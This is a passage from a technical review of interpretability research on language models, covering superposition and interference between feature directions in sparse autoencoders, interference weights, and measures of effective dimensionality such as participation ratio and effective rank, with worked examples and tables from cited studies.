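The mean squared cosine fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the hidden size. Liu and colleagues called the data quite noisy and did not fit a line to them. They concluded that language models are in strong superposition because every row had a nonzero length and the vocabularies were much larger than the hidden sizes.

The trend is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it may seem, because random directions also have a mean squared cosine of 1/m, and no arrangement can have a much lower one. For the smallest GPT-2 model, with 50,257 tokens and 768 dimensions, the minimum is 0.00128 and the random value is 0.00130. A score near 1/m therefore cannot distinguish directions that training has carefully spaced from random ones. The spread of the overlaps is more informative. In toy models with similarly frequent features, Liu and colleagues found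 that the squared overlaps of the longer directions varied less than those of random directions, which suggests that training had spaced them more evenly.

Using tokens as features also guarantees overlapping rows in any model with more tokens than dimensions, whatever the model has learned. Liu and colleagues call this a naive mapping. The rows are also readout vectors, v_i in the notation above, so their overlap need not equal the interference between the features they read.

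Liu and colleagues use the trend to explain why wider models make better predictions. In their toy models with strong superposition and similarly frequent features, the loss comes from squared overlaps and falls as 1/m. In the language models, the size-dependent part of the loss fell as 1/m raised to the power 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted exponent of 1. The fit does not isolate the effect of interference, because wider models usually have more layers too, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the processing in those layers may contribute a loss that shrinks at a similar rate.

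For features other than tokens, researchers usually measure the overlaps between an SAE's learned directions. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, fine-tuned an SAE with 65,536 directions in the middle of Gemma 2 2B, a 26-layer language model. They penalised squared overlaps at three strengths and found that overlap was highest in an SAE with no penalty. They take this as confirmation that features do not become orthogonal on their own, but a penalty on overlap should reduce overlap in any case. Comparing the unpenalised directions with random ones would be a better test.

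Miller and colleagues' second experiment shows that overlap can have practical effects. After fine-tuning the language model around each SAE, they replaced the feature for one man's name with the feature for another while the model solved arithmetic word problems. The new name appeared in the answer about 62% of the time without the penalty and 75% with the strongest penalty. Accuracy on the problems did not change significantly.

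Overlap between SAE directions also depends on the SAE's settings. In a toy model with known features, *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) found that the overlap was close to its lowest when the number of active SAE entries per input matched the number of active features. With other settings, the overlap was higher even though the underlying features were the same. Two SAEs trained on the same layer can therefore give different interference scores.

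### Interference in the weights between features

Overlap between features in two successive layers also affects the connections between those layers. If a weight matrix A maps activations from one layer to the next, the effective weight from feature j to feature i is v_i · (A w_j), where w_j is the direction of feature j in the first layer and v_i is the readout vector for feature i in the second. Because many features share the same dimensions, this weight can be nonzero even when a connection between the two features serves no purpose in the model's computation. Researchers at Anthropic call such connections interference weights.

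*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) studies interference weights in a model with 100 features in 20 dimensions. The model's task is to reproduce its input, so each feature should connect only to itself. The effective weights are the entries of WᵀW, and the 9,900 off-diagonal entries correspond to connections the task does not require. If every feature direction had length 1, the squares of these off-diagonal entries would add up to at least 100 × 80/20 = 400, compared with 100 for the diagonal.

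Olah and colleagues consider two definitions of interference in weights. The first compares each weight with its ideal value, the one it would have if the features did not need to share dimensions. Under the second, they set a weight to zero and count it as interference if the loss barely changes or falls.

Olah and colleagues also trained a second copy of the toy model from a different random start. The useful weights were strongly positive in both copies, but the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other. Anthropic researchers had seen similar patterns in 2023 between the SAE features of a one-layer language model and its output tokens. This suggests that real models have interference weights, but Olah and colleagues did not measure them in a large model. They describe their note as very preliminary and ask readers to treat its claims with low confidence.

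Discarding small weights does not reliably remove interference, because interference weights are not always smaller than useful ones. In the one-layer model, the two kinds overlapped in size for a feature that responds to base64, a way of writing data as text. Olah and colleagues reproduced this overlap in a second toy model, with 128 features in 16 dimensions and a more complicated task.

Testing every weight by its effect on the loss is impractical for large models, since ten million features have 100 trillion pairs. Olah and colleagues therefore tried signs of a useful weight that are easier to compute, such as its size, its average effect on the next feature and how often it has an effect. These signs looked much more promising when judged by how much of the useful weights' total effect on the loss they retained than by how many of those weights they found. Average effect and frequency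 depend on which features are active on actual inputs, which can't be determined from the feature directions alone.

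## Interference as it occurs on real inputs

The effect of overlap between two feature directions depends on which of the features are active. Suppose the directions for "this text is French" and "this text is Finnish" have an overlap of 0.5. Few texts are in both languages, so the activation vector rarely contains both directions. On most French texts, the reconstruction contains the French direction but not the Finnish one, so their overlap does not affect it. A cosine score still gives this pair the same weight as two equally overlapping features that are active together on every text.

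The overlap can still mislead a readout. On a French text, the tied readout for Finnish returns half the value of the French feature.

### One feature active, or both

Gurnee and colleagues distinguish two kinds of interference between a pair of features. *Alternating interference* occurs when only one feature is active, and the model has to identify which one. *Simultaneous interference* occurs when both are active, and the model has to detect both without mistaking the combination for one feature at a higher strength.

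Suppose features A and B each take the value 0 or 1, and their directions have length 1 and an overlap of 0.3. The table compares a linear readout of A with a non-linear one. The non-linear readout subtracts 0.3 from the linear readout, applies a ReLU, and divides by 0.7 so that A alone still gives 1.

| Active features | Correct value of A | Linear readout | Non-linear readout |
|---|---|---|---|
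| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B only | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| A only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 1.3 | 1.43 |

The ReLU removes the alternating interference completely, but the error when both features are active grows from 0.3 to 0.43. Correcting that error too would require a function that rises between 0.3 and 1 and then stays flat. The ReLU keeps rising, as does the GELU, a smooth relative that Pythia models use in their MLP layers. Gurnee and colleagues therefore consider simultaneous interference much harder for a model to handle than alternating interference. Subtracting a second ReLU that starts at 1 would fix this example, but no correction is possible when the feature directions are exactly opposite, as in the earlier example of two features in one dimension.

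Interference is a bigger problem for features with a continuous range of values. In the example, a linear readout of 0.3 could mean that B is 1 or that A is 0.3. The non-linear readout returns 0 in both cases, and it reduces a true value of 0.5 to 0.29. Shi and colleagues describe the same trade-off in toy models, where a non-linear decoder suppresses small interference but also shrinks the features' values.

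The two kinds of interference also become rarer at different rates as features activate less often. If two independent features are each active with probability p, exactly one is active (alternating interference) with probability 2p(1 − p), and both are active (simultaneous interference) with probability p². Lowering p from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces the first probability from 18% to about 2% and the second from 1% to 0.01%. The benefit of representing a feature falls roughly in proportion to p. Relative to that benefit, the harm from alternating interference therefore stays about the same as features become rarer, while the harm from simultaneous interference shrinks. Gurnee and colleagues infer that simultaneous interference largely determines whether a model uses superposition.

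Features that are never active on the same token cannot cause simultaneous interference. For example, the phrases "social security" and "prime factors" cannot both end at the same token. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer of a Pythia model that each responded to "social security" and to many unrelated phrases. The sum of the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other token combination they observed.

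In a large set of features, interference between simultaneously active features can be rare for any given pair and still occur on every token. Consider an SAE that has 16,384 directions, activates 40 of them per token and uses all of them equally often. Any given pair is active together on only about six tokens in a million, but each active feature has 39 others active alongside it. The total interference depends on how much the active features overlap.

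### Effective interference

Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, define a score that combines overlap with how an SAE uses its directions. For two directions w_i and w_j of length 1, with activations z_i and z_j that are never negative, the effective interference is

I_ij = (w_i · w_j) E[z_i z_j] = ρ_ij π_ij M_ij

where E is the average over inputs. The overlap ρ_ij is the dot product of the directions, the co-activation frequency π_ij is the share of inputs on which both are active, and M_ij is the average product of their activations on those inputs.

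| Pair | Overlap | Co-activation frequency | Average product | Effective interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large overlap, never used | 0.9 | 0 | none | 0 |
| Small overlap, often used | 0.05 | 0.1 | 4 | 0.02 |
| Large overlap, rarely used | 0.5 | 0.01 | 4 | 0.02 |

The last two pairs have the same score but affect a readout very differently. If both activations are 2, a tied readout of one feature is off by 0.1 on one input in ten for the often-used pair, and by 1 on one input in a hundred for the rarely used pair. Costa and Tolooshams therefore recommend looking at the three factors as well as their product.

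Scoring interference by overlap alone means treating E[z_i z_j] as equal for all pairs, which would make effective interference proportional to overlap.

The formula comes from the squared length of the reconstruction. With two active directions,

|z_i w_i + z_j w_j|² = z_i² + z_j² + 2(w_i · w_j) z_i z_j

The first two terms are the separate contributions of the features, and the last is their interaction. When both activations are 2 and the overlap is 0.5, the separate contributions total 8 and the interaction adds 4. If the overlap is −0.5 instead, the interaction subtracts 4. Costa and Tolooshams call positive interactions constructive and negative ones destructive. Averaged over inputs, the squared length of the whole reconstruction, which they call its energy, equals the sum of the separate contributions plus twice the sum of I_ij over all pairs.

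A constructive interaction in this sense may improve or worsen the reconstruction, because a longer vector may be closer to the original activation or further from it. Prieto and colleagues' example of "December" and "Christmas" shows how it can help. Suppose each word's direction has a squared length of 0.77 and the dot product of the two directions is 0.23. When both words occur, the tied readout of each is 0.77 + 0.23 = 1, which is correct. When only one occurs, its readout is 0.77 and the absent word's is 0.23 instead of 0. If the words nearly always occur together, this arrangement is accurate and needs shorter directions than an orthogonal one. Costa and Tolooshams note that constructive interference increased in Prieto and colleagues' toy models when training included weight decay, which penalises large weights.

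Effective interference is zero for features that are never active together, so it largely leaves out alternating interference. However, it uses the SAE encoder's activations, which can be wrong. If the encoder wrongly activates the Finnish entry on a French text, the French and Finnish entries count as active together, and their overlap contributes to the score.

### Effective interference in trained SAEs

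Costa and Tolooshams trained SAEs with 16,384 features on the 768-dimensional residual stream after layer 8 of Pythia-160M. Each SAE activated about 40 features per token. They compared four SAE designs. For each design, they started with a version that has no bias and uses the same direction to read each feature and to reconstruct the input from it. They then relaxed these constraints one at a time.

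In the constrained SAEs, the squared overlap between directions rose during training, while squared effective interference peaked and then fell. Training started from random directions, so the rise suggests that the learned directions overlap more than random ones. Miller and colleagues lacked this comparison with random directions when they argued that features do not become orthogonal on their own.

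The two trends can differ because training acts on a pair's overlap directly only when both features are active. For a constrained SAE and an input that activates exactly two features, Costa and Tolooshams show that a small gradient step of size η changes their overlap from ρ to approximately

ρ (1 − 2η |z_i w_i − z_j w_j|²)

With activations of 2, an overlap of 0.5 and η = 0.01, the squared length is 4 and the overlap falls to 0.46. A negative overlap would move towards zero in the same way. Pairs that are rarely active together seldom get this correction. In the trained SAEs, pairs that were often and strongly active together had overlaps close to zero, as the derivation predicts, although it does not cover tokens with 40 active features.

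Relaxing the constraints lets the encoder compensate for overlap in other ways. A bias can subtract the average interference that a feature receives when it is active, although it cannot correct each input separately. The encoder can also scale down its readout. If a feature has an average activation of 2 and receives average interference of 0.5, the predicted scaling factor is 1/(1 + 0.5/2) = 0.8. The learned biases and scaling factors were generally close to these predictions.

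An untied SAE learns its readout vectors separately from its directions. Pairs of features that were often and strongly active together tended to have directions with positive overlaps, but each feature's readout vector was nearly perpendicular to the other's direction. The SAE could therefore keep constructive interactions in its reconstruction while preventing most of the interference in its readouts.

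In these untied SAEs, Costa and Tolooshams found that constructive and destructive interactions added up to roughly 40 to 50% of the reconstruction energy, ignoring their signs. Subtracting the destructive interactions from the constructive ones left a net share of about 15 to 25%. For example, 32.5% constructive and 12.5% destructive interactions would give a total of 45% and a net of 20%.

The net score can therefore hide a lot of interference. In the constrained SAEs, large positive and negative interactions nearly cancelled, most clearly in the JumpReLU design, which learns an activation threshold for each entry. The score averages over all pairs and inputs, so a destructive interaction between two features on one text can offset a constructive interaction between two other features on another text without correcting it. Reporting the positive and negative totals separately avoids this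 problem.

An SAE can have a large total interference and still reconstruct activations well. The untied SAEs had the most constructive interference, but they left 8.3 to 8.8% of the variance of the activations unexplained, compared with 10.0 to 12.6% for the constrained ones. Minimising effective interference is therefore not a reliable way to choose an SAE. This comparison does not show that interference itself was beneficial, because the untied SAEs' extra freedom may explain the improvement.

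The score also depends on the SAE's training method. Costa and Tolooshams examined publicly released SAEs for a layer of Gemma 2 2B and for the same Pythia layer, with the same number of directions and the same target of 40 active entries. The released SAEs generally had even higher effective interference than their own untied SAEs. Costa and Tolooshams suggest that differences in training, including longer training, may contribute.

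Scores for particular pairs are harder to reproduce than overall trends. When Costa and Tolooshams retrained with different random starts, the trends in overlap and effective interference were stable, but the directions changed. For TopK, which keeps only the 40 largest entries, 8.9% of the directions matched a direction in another run with a cosine similarity above 0.9. Most of the other experiments used a single random start.

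Costa and Tolooshams stress that effective interference describes the SAE's decomposition of the activations. It does not measure interactions between the model's true features or show whether an interaction affects the model's behaviour. For instance, an SAE might split one feature with value 2 into two identical entries, each with an activation of 1. The reconstruction would be the same, with an energy of 4, but half of that energy would count as constructive interference even though the model itself had only one feature and no interference.

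### Measuring interference by changing a feature

In intervention experiments, researchers change a model's input or something inside the model and test whether its output changes. Gong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Signal in the Noise*, used SAEs to find pairs of features in Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small that interfered despite having unrelated meanings. They changed prompts, tokens, features and neurons, and measured how the model's next-token probabilities shifted.

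They report that interventions based on interference patterns shared by the two small models also had predictable effects on larger Llama and Gemma models. This suggests that some interference is not accidental. By contrast, interference weights in two separately trained copies of Olah and colleagues' toy model were unrelated. The difference may arise because the language models all learned from text with similar correlations between features. Features that look unrelated to a person may still occur in similar contexts, and their interaction could then be useful to the model.

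Changing a feature should have an intended effect on the predictions, so a shift in them is not necessarily interference. Miller and colleagues swapped names in arithmetic word problems, which makes interference easier to separate from the intended effect because ideally the solution would change only where the name appears. They also swapped animals and locations.

To justify their penalty on overlap, Miller and colleagues derived an upper bound on the error that overlap causes after an edit. In a simplified model with n features, of which K random ones are active with variance σ², the bound on the average squared error is proportional to

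(n − 1) μ (Kσ² + δ²)

where μ is the mean squared overlap and δ is the size of the edit. Lowering μ lowers the bound but does not guarantee a smaller error. The derivation also assumes that all pairs of features are equally likely to be active together, so it ignores the differences in use that effective interference takes into account.

Miller and colleagues measured side effects in two ways. The first is ROUGE-L recall, the share of tokens in the original solution that also appear, in the same order, in the solution after the edit. A higher value means less of the text changed. The second is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the SAE features active in the two solutions, where a lower value means a smaller change. The table compares SAEs trained with no penalty to those trained with the strongest penalty, and brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

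| Edited concept | ROUGE-L recall, no penalty | ROUGE-L recall, strongest penalty | Divergence, no penalty | Divergence, strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 0.763 (0.756–0.771) | 0.773 (0.766–0.779) | 0.222 (0.219–0.225) | 0.214 (0.211–0.217) |
| Animals | 0.761 (0.741–0.774) | 0.819 (0.803–0.835) | 0.259 (0.248–0.272) | 0.246 (0.234–0.259) |
| Locations | 0.898 (0.879–0.914) | 0.894 (0.879–0.905) | 0.236 (0.202–0.269) | 0.182 (0.167–0.198) |

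Only the divergence improved clearly enough on names and locations for the confidence intervals not to overlap, and only ROUGE-L recall did so on animals. The paper's main text reports the clear gain in ROUGE-L recall for locations, but the detailed results show it for animals and show no improvement for locations.

The results for the two weaker penalties make the link between overlap and side effects less convincing. Overlap fell steadily as the penalty increased, but for names, both weaker penalties gave worse results than no penalty on both measures. The divergence was 0.254 with the weakest penalty and 0.235 with the middle one, compared with 0.222 without any. For locations, neither weaker penalty improved either measure. Average results improved at every penalty strength only on the animal dataset.

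The improvements could have causes other than the reduced overlap. With the strongest penalty, the SAE used only about two-thirds as many features as it did without the penalty, and Miller and colleagues fine-tuned the language model separately around each SAE. The results suggest that a large reduction in overlap can make edits more precise, but they do not support using an overlap score to predict side effects.

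Effective interference might not predict an edit's side effects well either, because the edit changes which features are active together. Miller and colleagues inserted each new name or animal at a fixed activation of 200, whatever the surrounding text. A pair of features that never occurs together in ordinary text has an effective interference of zero, but an edit can activate both at once. Predicting the side effects would require measuring the overlap between the inserted feature and the features active in the edited text, and estimating how later layers respond to the combination.

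## Effective dimensionality and its size in language model layers

Effective dimensionality describes how many directions a layer's activation vectors spread over as the model processes text. This number can be far smaller than the hidden size m. Researchers can compute it from the activations alone, whereas interference scores require them to estimate feature directions first.

### From activations to a spectrum

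The computation, which *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (2025) sets out explicitly, starts with a large sample of text. Researchers run the model on it, store the activation vector h_t of each of N tokens, and subtract the average vector h̄ from each one. They then form the covariance matrix

Cov = (1/N) Σ_t (h_t − h̄)(h_t − h̄)ᵀ

and compute its eigenvalues λ_1 ≥ λ_2 ≥ … ≥ λ_m. Each eigenvalue is the variance of the activations along one of m perpendicular directions, the principal components. The list of eigenvalues is the spectrum, and p_i = λ_i / Σ_j λ_j is the share of the total variance along direction i.

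If the activations vary equally in every direction, each share is 1/m. If they all lie on one line, the first share is 1 and the rest are 0. Three common measures summarise the cases in between:

- The **participation ratio** is PR = (Σ_i λ_i)² / Σ_i λ_i², which equals 1 / Σ_i p_i².
- The **effective rank** is exp(−Σ_i p_i log p_i), the exponential of the entropy of the shares.
- The **90 percent count** is the smallest number of principal components that together hold at least 90% of the variance.

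When k directions share the variance equally and the others have none, the participation ratio and the effective rank both equal k, and the 90 percent count is 0.9k, rounded up. On uneven spectra the measures can differ greatly. For example, if a 768-dimensional layer has half its variance in one direction and the rest spread evenly over the other 767, the participation ratio is about 4 and the 90 percent count is 615.

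| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Participation ratio | 4 |
| Effective rank | 55 |
| 90 percent count | 615 |

The participation ratio is one divided by the sum of the squared variance shares. If one direction holds half the variance and 767 others split the rest equally, the large direction contributes 0.25 to the sum and the others together contribute only 0.0003. A direction with half the variance therefore keeps the participation ratio at or below 4, however many other directions the activations use. Small shares affect the entropy more than the participation ratio, which *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) gives as the reason the two measures can diverge when many weak directions hold much of the variance. The 90% count is high in this example because reaching 90% takes 614 of the weak directions as well as the large one.

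Studies can use the same name for different formulas. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, compute the effective rank from the singular values of the centred activations, following its original definition. Singular values are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues. In the example, the large eigenvalue is 767 times each small one, but the large singular value is only about 28 times each small one. Using singular values therefore makes the spectrum look much flatter and raises the effective rank from 55 to about 708.

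*Variable-Width Transformers* (2026) uses "participation ratio" in a second sense, applying the formula to the energy of each coordinate (its squared activation summed over tokens) instead of to eigenvalues. This version measures how evenly energy is spread across a layer's neurons. If all the neurons had equal energy and perfectly correlated activations, this version would equal the number of neurons, while the participation ratio of the covariance would be 1.

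### Intrinsic dimension

All these measures describe straight directions. Points spread evenly around a circle have a participation ratio of 2, although a single number, the angle, locates each point. The intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe small movements within the set of activation vectors. For the circle, it is 1.

Researchers usually estimate intrinsic dimension from the distances between neighbouring vectors. A common estimator, TwoNN, computes the ratio μ = r_2/r_1 for each vector, where r_1 and r_2 are the distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. If the vectors lie on a surface with d local dimensions, and their density is roughly constant over these short distances, the probability that μ exceeds a value x ≥ 1 is x^(−d). The median ratio is therefore 2 on a line but only about 1.035 in 20 dimensions, where the volume around a point grows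 so quickly with distance that the second neighbour is usually barely farther away than the first.

The estimate of d is the number of vectors divided by the sum of their log ratios:

d = N / Σ_t log μ_t

With TwoNN, an average log ratio of 0.05 gives a dimension of 20. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) compares TwoNN with an estimator by Levina and Bickel that uses more neighbours.

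The intrinsic dimension can be higher or lower than the participation ratio. Normally distributed activations with the half-variance spectrum vary along all 768 directions, so their intrinsic dimension is 768 and their participation ratio is 4. A thin curve that winds through all 768 dimensions has an intrinsic dimension of 1 and could have a participation ratio of several hundred.

### The link between participation ratio and overlap

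The participation ratio has an exact relation to the overlap between feature directions in one simple case. Suppose that h = Wf, that the n features are independent with equal variance v, and that every feature direction has length 1. The covariance matrix is then v WWᵀ, which has the same nonzero eigenvalues as v WᵀW. As in the earlier proof of the least possible overlap, the eigenvalues of WᵀW add up to n, and their squares add up to n plus the summed squared overlap. The factor v cancels in the participation ratio, so

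PR = n² / (n + Σ_{i≠j} (w_i · w_j)²)

The toy model's pentagon has five features and a summed squared overlap of 7.5, so its participation ratio is 25/12.5 = 2, the number of dimensions. If q is the mean squared overlap over all pairs, the same relation becomes

1/PR = 1/n + (1 − 1/n) q

When the number of features is much larger than their participation ratio (PR), their mean squared overlap is approximately 1/PR. For example, 7,680 features with a participation ratio of 10 would have a mean squared overlap of about 0.1, compared with 0.0013 for random directions in 768 dimensions.

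Inferring overlap from a measured participation ratio is much less reliable, because the features of a real model need not be independent or have equal variance. The half-variance spectrum could come from 768 orthogonal features, one of which accounts for half the variance. The participation ratio would be 4, and the approximation would give a mean squared overlap of 0.25 when the true value is 0. Correlation can also lower the participation ratio without any overlap. For example, two orthogonal features that always have equal values vary along a single line, so their participation ratio is 1.

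The participation ratio does not determine the number of features either. It is 3 both for the six icosahedron lines in three dimensions and for three orthogonal features. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* distinguishes the participation ratio and effective rank, which count dimensions, from measures of how many features a layer represents per neuron.

### Centring, scaling and sampling

Skipping the centring step can greatly change the result. If activations vary equally in 768 directions, with variance 1 in each, around an average vector of length 27.7 (about the length of a typical deviation from the average), the centred participation ratio is 768. Without centring, the average vector adds about as much to one direction as the total variance in all the others, which reproduces the half-variance spectrum and a participation ratio of 4. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial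 Hivemind?* likewise reports smaller values for uncentred text embeddings, because the average direction dominates their spectrum.

Rescaling individual coordinates can change the participation ratio, unlike rotating the axes, which preserves the eigenvalues. One common rescaling is standardisation, which divides each centred coordinate by its standard deviation. If the large direction in the half-variance example lies along one coordinate, standardisation raises the participation ratio from 4 to 768. If that direction is spread equally over all 768 coordinates, the ratio stays at 4 because every coordinate already has the same variance. Transformers usually normalise the residual stream before passing it to each block, so measurements taken before and after that step can also differ.

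The number of tokens sets a ceiling. After centring, N vectors span at most N − 1 dimensions, and even well above that limit a small sample makes the spectrum look more uneven than it is. For independent, normally distributed vectors, the participation ratio of a sample, PR_N, is approximately given by

1/PR_N = 1/PR + 1/N

If the true participation ratio is 768, a sample of 768 vectors gives an estimate of about 384, and a sample of 7,680 gives about 698. If the true value is 10, 768 vectors are enough to give 9.9, so small samples mainly underestimate high values. The effective rank usually needs more data than the participation ratio because it depends more on the weak directions. Neighbouring tokens in a text have similar activations, so 10,000 tokens from ten texts contain less information than 10,000 tokens from different texts.

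*Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) divides both measures by the smaller of N and m to make models comparable. This adjusts for the maximum possible value, but the result can still be too low. For example, 768 vectors that vary equally in all 768 dimensions would score about 0.5 instead of 1. Using many more tokens is safer. Wang and colleagues used 10 million vectors and repeated one effective-rank calculation on five different samples, which gave a mean of 2,523 and a standard deviation of 0.4.

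Results also depend on which tokens the sample includes. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) uses only the last token of each input, while many other studies use every token. Pooling tokens from different positions adds the variation between the positions' average activations to the variation within each position. Suppose the average activation drifts along one direction as a text gets longer, and this drift accounts for half the total variance. The participation ratio could then be close to 768 at any one position but about 4 for all positions together. Subtracting each position's own average, instead of one overall average, would remove the drift.

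### Rogue dimensions and anisotropy

In trained transformers, one or a few coordinates of the activation vectors often have far larger values than the rest. Researchers first noticed this through anisotropy, which Ethayarajh defined in 2019 as the average cosine between the activation vectors of randomly chosen tokens. This average was close to 1 in the last layer of GPT-2, which suggested that all activations there point in nearly the same direction.

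In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) traced most of this to what they called rogue dimensions. They measured how much each coordinate contributed to the cosine, using 500,000 token pairs from Wikipedia and four models with 768 dimensions. In two layers of XLNet, a 2019 transformer, a single coordinate contributed more than 99% of the average cosine. In XLNet's final layer, one coordinate averaged 180, while the others averaged −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

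Centring would remove the rogue dimensions' averages but not their unusually high variance. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed the strongest one from XLNet's final layer, cosines computed from the remaining coordinates explained only 2.8% of the variance in the original cosines. In GPT-2's final layer, the figure was 82% after removing one coordinate and 23% after removing three. These coordinates' values correlated strongly with token position and punctuation, so the position effects described above may partly come from them.

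Timkey and van Schijndel also set one coordinate at a time to zero and measured how much the models' predicted word probabilities changed. The high-variance coordinates that dominated the cosines were not the ones that affected the predictions most, although the mismatch was smaller in BERT. They recommend standardising the coordinates, after which the cosines agreed better with human judgements of word similarity. Standardisation gives every coordinate the same variance, so effective dimensionality measured afterwards depends on how strongly the coordinates correlate and no longer on differences in their variance.

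### Massive activations

A massive activation is a coordinate whose value on particular tokens, typically the first token or punctuation, can be a thousand or more times larger than usual. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found that a single coordinate in the input to one MLP block controls whether a token develops massive activations, and that its position is fixed for each model.

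Once massive activations form, the residual stream carries them through later layers. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) observed this in a GPT model and in Pythia-160M, where they appeared in early layers. Without residual connections, they still formed early but mostly did not persist. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traced their onset to one layer and found that later layers direct much of their attention to the first token.

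One such token can determine the whole spectrum. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved a lower bound for the uncentred activations of a single prompt. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. The largest share is then

p_1 ≥ (M + αR) / (M + R)

where α, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the other vectors align with the first. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens where the first vector is 100 times as long as each of the others, M is about ten times R. Even with α = 0, the largest share is at least 0.91, so the participation ratio is at most 1.2, whatever the other 999 tokens represent. Centring barely helps, because one token in a thousand moves the average only slightly towards itself.

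Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested this explanation on six models, including Pythia, Llama 3 and Gemma, with arithmetic word problems as input. As the first token's vector grew longer between layers, the entropy of the spectrum fell, and the two changes had an average correlation of −0.9. When they removed what the first layer's MLP adds to the first token in Llama 3 8B, the entropy score stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. In this model, the low entropy that researchers had often observed in middle layers, called a compression valley, therefore came mostly from one token.

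Common remedies remove part of the data before summarising it. Wang and colleagues drop vectors whose length is more than five standard deviations from the mean. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025), which compares covariance matrices between layers, drops the top singular direction because an outlier often dominates it. Dropping the top direction in the half-variance example would raise the participation ratio from 4 to 767, so a study that excludes data in these ways should report the value with and without the exclusion.

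The excluded massive activations may still be useful to the model. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) gave models of 160 and 290 million parameters a separate, protected channel for their predictions, to test whether massive activations would become unnecessary. The models formed them again inside that channel, which the paper takes as evidence that they serve a function. Effective dimensionality computed without them describes only how the ordinary tokens vary, though that is often the more useful quantity.

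### Participation ratios in trained models

In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) measured the participation ratio of the centred residual stream in 12-layer transformers with 768 dimensions, the same size as the smallest GPT-2. He trained nine copies on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, from different random starts. In the five that trained successfully, the participation ratio fell to roughly 10 in the middle of the network (1.3% of the hidden size) and rose to 70 or more at the last layer (about 9%).

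Massive activations could contribute to this pattern. In the models that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues studied, the first token's vector was much longer than the others in the middle layers, and the lengths became more equal near the end. The participation ratio would therefore be low in the middle and higher at the end even if the ordinary tokens varied in the same number of directions throughout. Recomputing it without the first token would show how much of the pattern remains.

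Models of similar quality can have quite different participation ratios. Oskin trained models with a penalty that pushed every layer's activations towards the directions used for predicting the next token. The effective dimensionality of the earlier layers fell from about 25 to 14, while scores on three standard language tests stayed within the range of unmodified models. In another experiment, inserting a fixed rotation partway through the network roughly doubled the effective dimensionality, and quality stayed at its original level.

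A very low participation ratio may also be a sign of failed training. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) compares copies of a 768-dimensional model, using a table with one vector per vocabulary token at each layer. Averaged over the first five layers, the participation ratio was 98 to 107 in the copies that trained successfully and 30 to 46 in those that failed. Two of the failed copies fell to 2.2 and 1.1 at a single layer. The values of around 100 are compatible with Oskin's much lower ones, because a table of tokens leaves out how each token varies across contexts and weights rare and common tokens equally.

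### Effective ranks in trained models

The same kind of layer appears to use nearly all its dimensions when measured by effective rank. Wang and colleagues applied their singular-value version of this measure to the outputs of an attention block and an MLP block, and to the residual stream. The table gives their values for the middle layer of several models, with percentages of the hidden size in brackets. SlimPajama is a mixture of web text, code and scientific papers.

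| Model and data | Hidden size | Attention output | MLP output | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SlimPajama | 768 | 515 (67%) | 703 (92%) | 656 (85%) |
| Pythia-160M, SlimPajama | 768 | 434 (57%) | 594 (77%) | 662 (86%) |
| Pythia-2.8B, SlimPajama | 2,560 | 1,670 (65%) | 2,252 (88%) | 2,327 (91%) |
| Qwen3-4B, SlimPajama | 2,560 | 1,122 (44%) | 1,485 (58%) | 990 (39%) |
| Qwen3-8B, code | 4,096 | 2,410 (59%) | 3,495 (85%) | 2,000 (49%) |
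| Qwen3-8B, Chinese text | 4,096 | 2,356 (58%) | 3,558 (87%) | 3,140 (77%) |

In Llama-3.1-8B, the effective rank of the residual stream barely changes with depth. It is 3,664 at layer 7, 3,611 at layer 15 and 3,634 at layer 23, or 88 to 89% of the hidden size of 4,096. The effective rank of attention outputs is lower but rises across the same layers, from 2,351 to 2,506 and then 2,654.

Wang and colleagues conclude that attention outputs have an effective dimensionality of about 60% of the full space, compared with around 90% for MLP outputs and residual streams. They attribute the difference mainly to the matrix that combines the outputs of the attention heads, which compresses them into a smaller subspace. The conclusion fits Llama, GPT-2 and Pythia well, but not every Qwen3 result. In Qwen3-4B, and in Qwen3-8B on code, the residual stream has a lower effective rank than the attention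 output. The value can also vary widely with the data, from 49% on code to 77% on Chinese text in the residual stream of Qwen3-8B.

The paper's first version, *Attention Layers Add Into Low-Dimensional Residual Subspaces* (2025), also reports about 60% for attention outputs, but as the share of directions that hold 99% of the variance. The two measures can give different results. In the half-variance example, 753 directions, or 98% of the dimensions, hold 99% of the variance, while the singular-value effective rank is 92% and the participation ratio is 0.5%.

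Even when a layer's participation ratio is low, directions with little variance can still affect the model's predictions. Wang and colleagues replaced the activations in the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B with their projection onto the directions with the most variance, and added directions until the model recovered 99% of the prediction quality lost by setting the activations to zero. This took 39% of the directions for attention outputs, 95% for MLP outputs and 97% for the residual stream.

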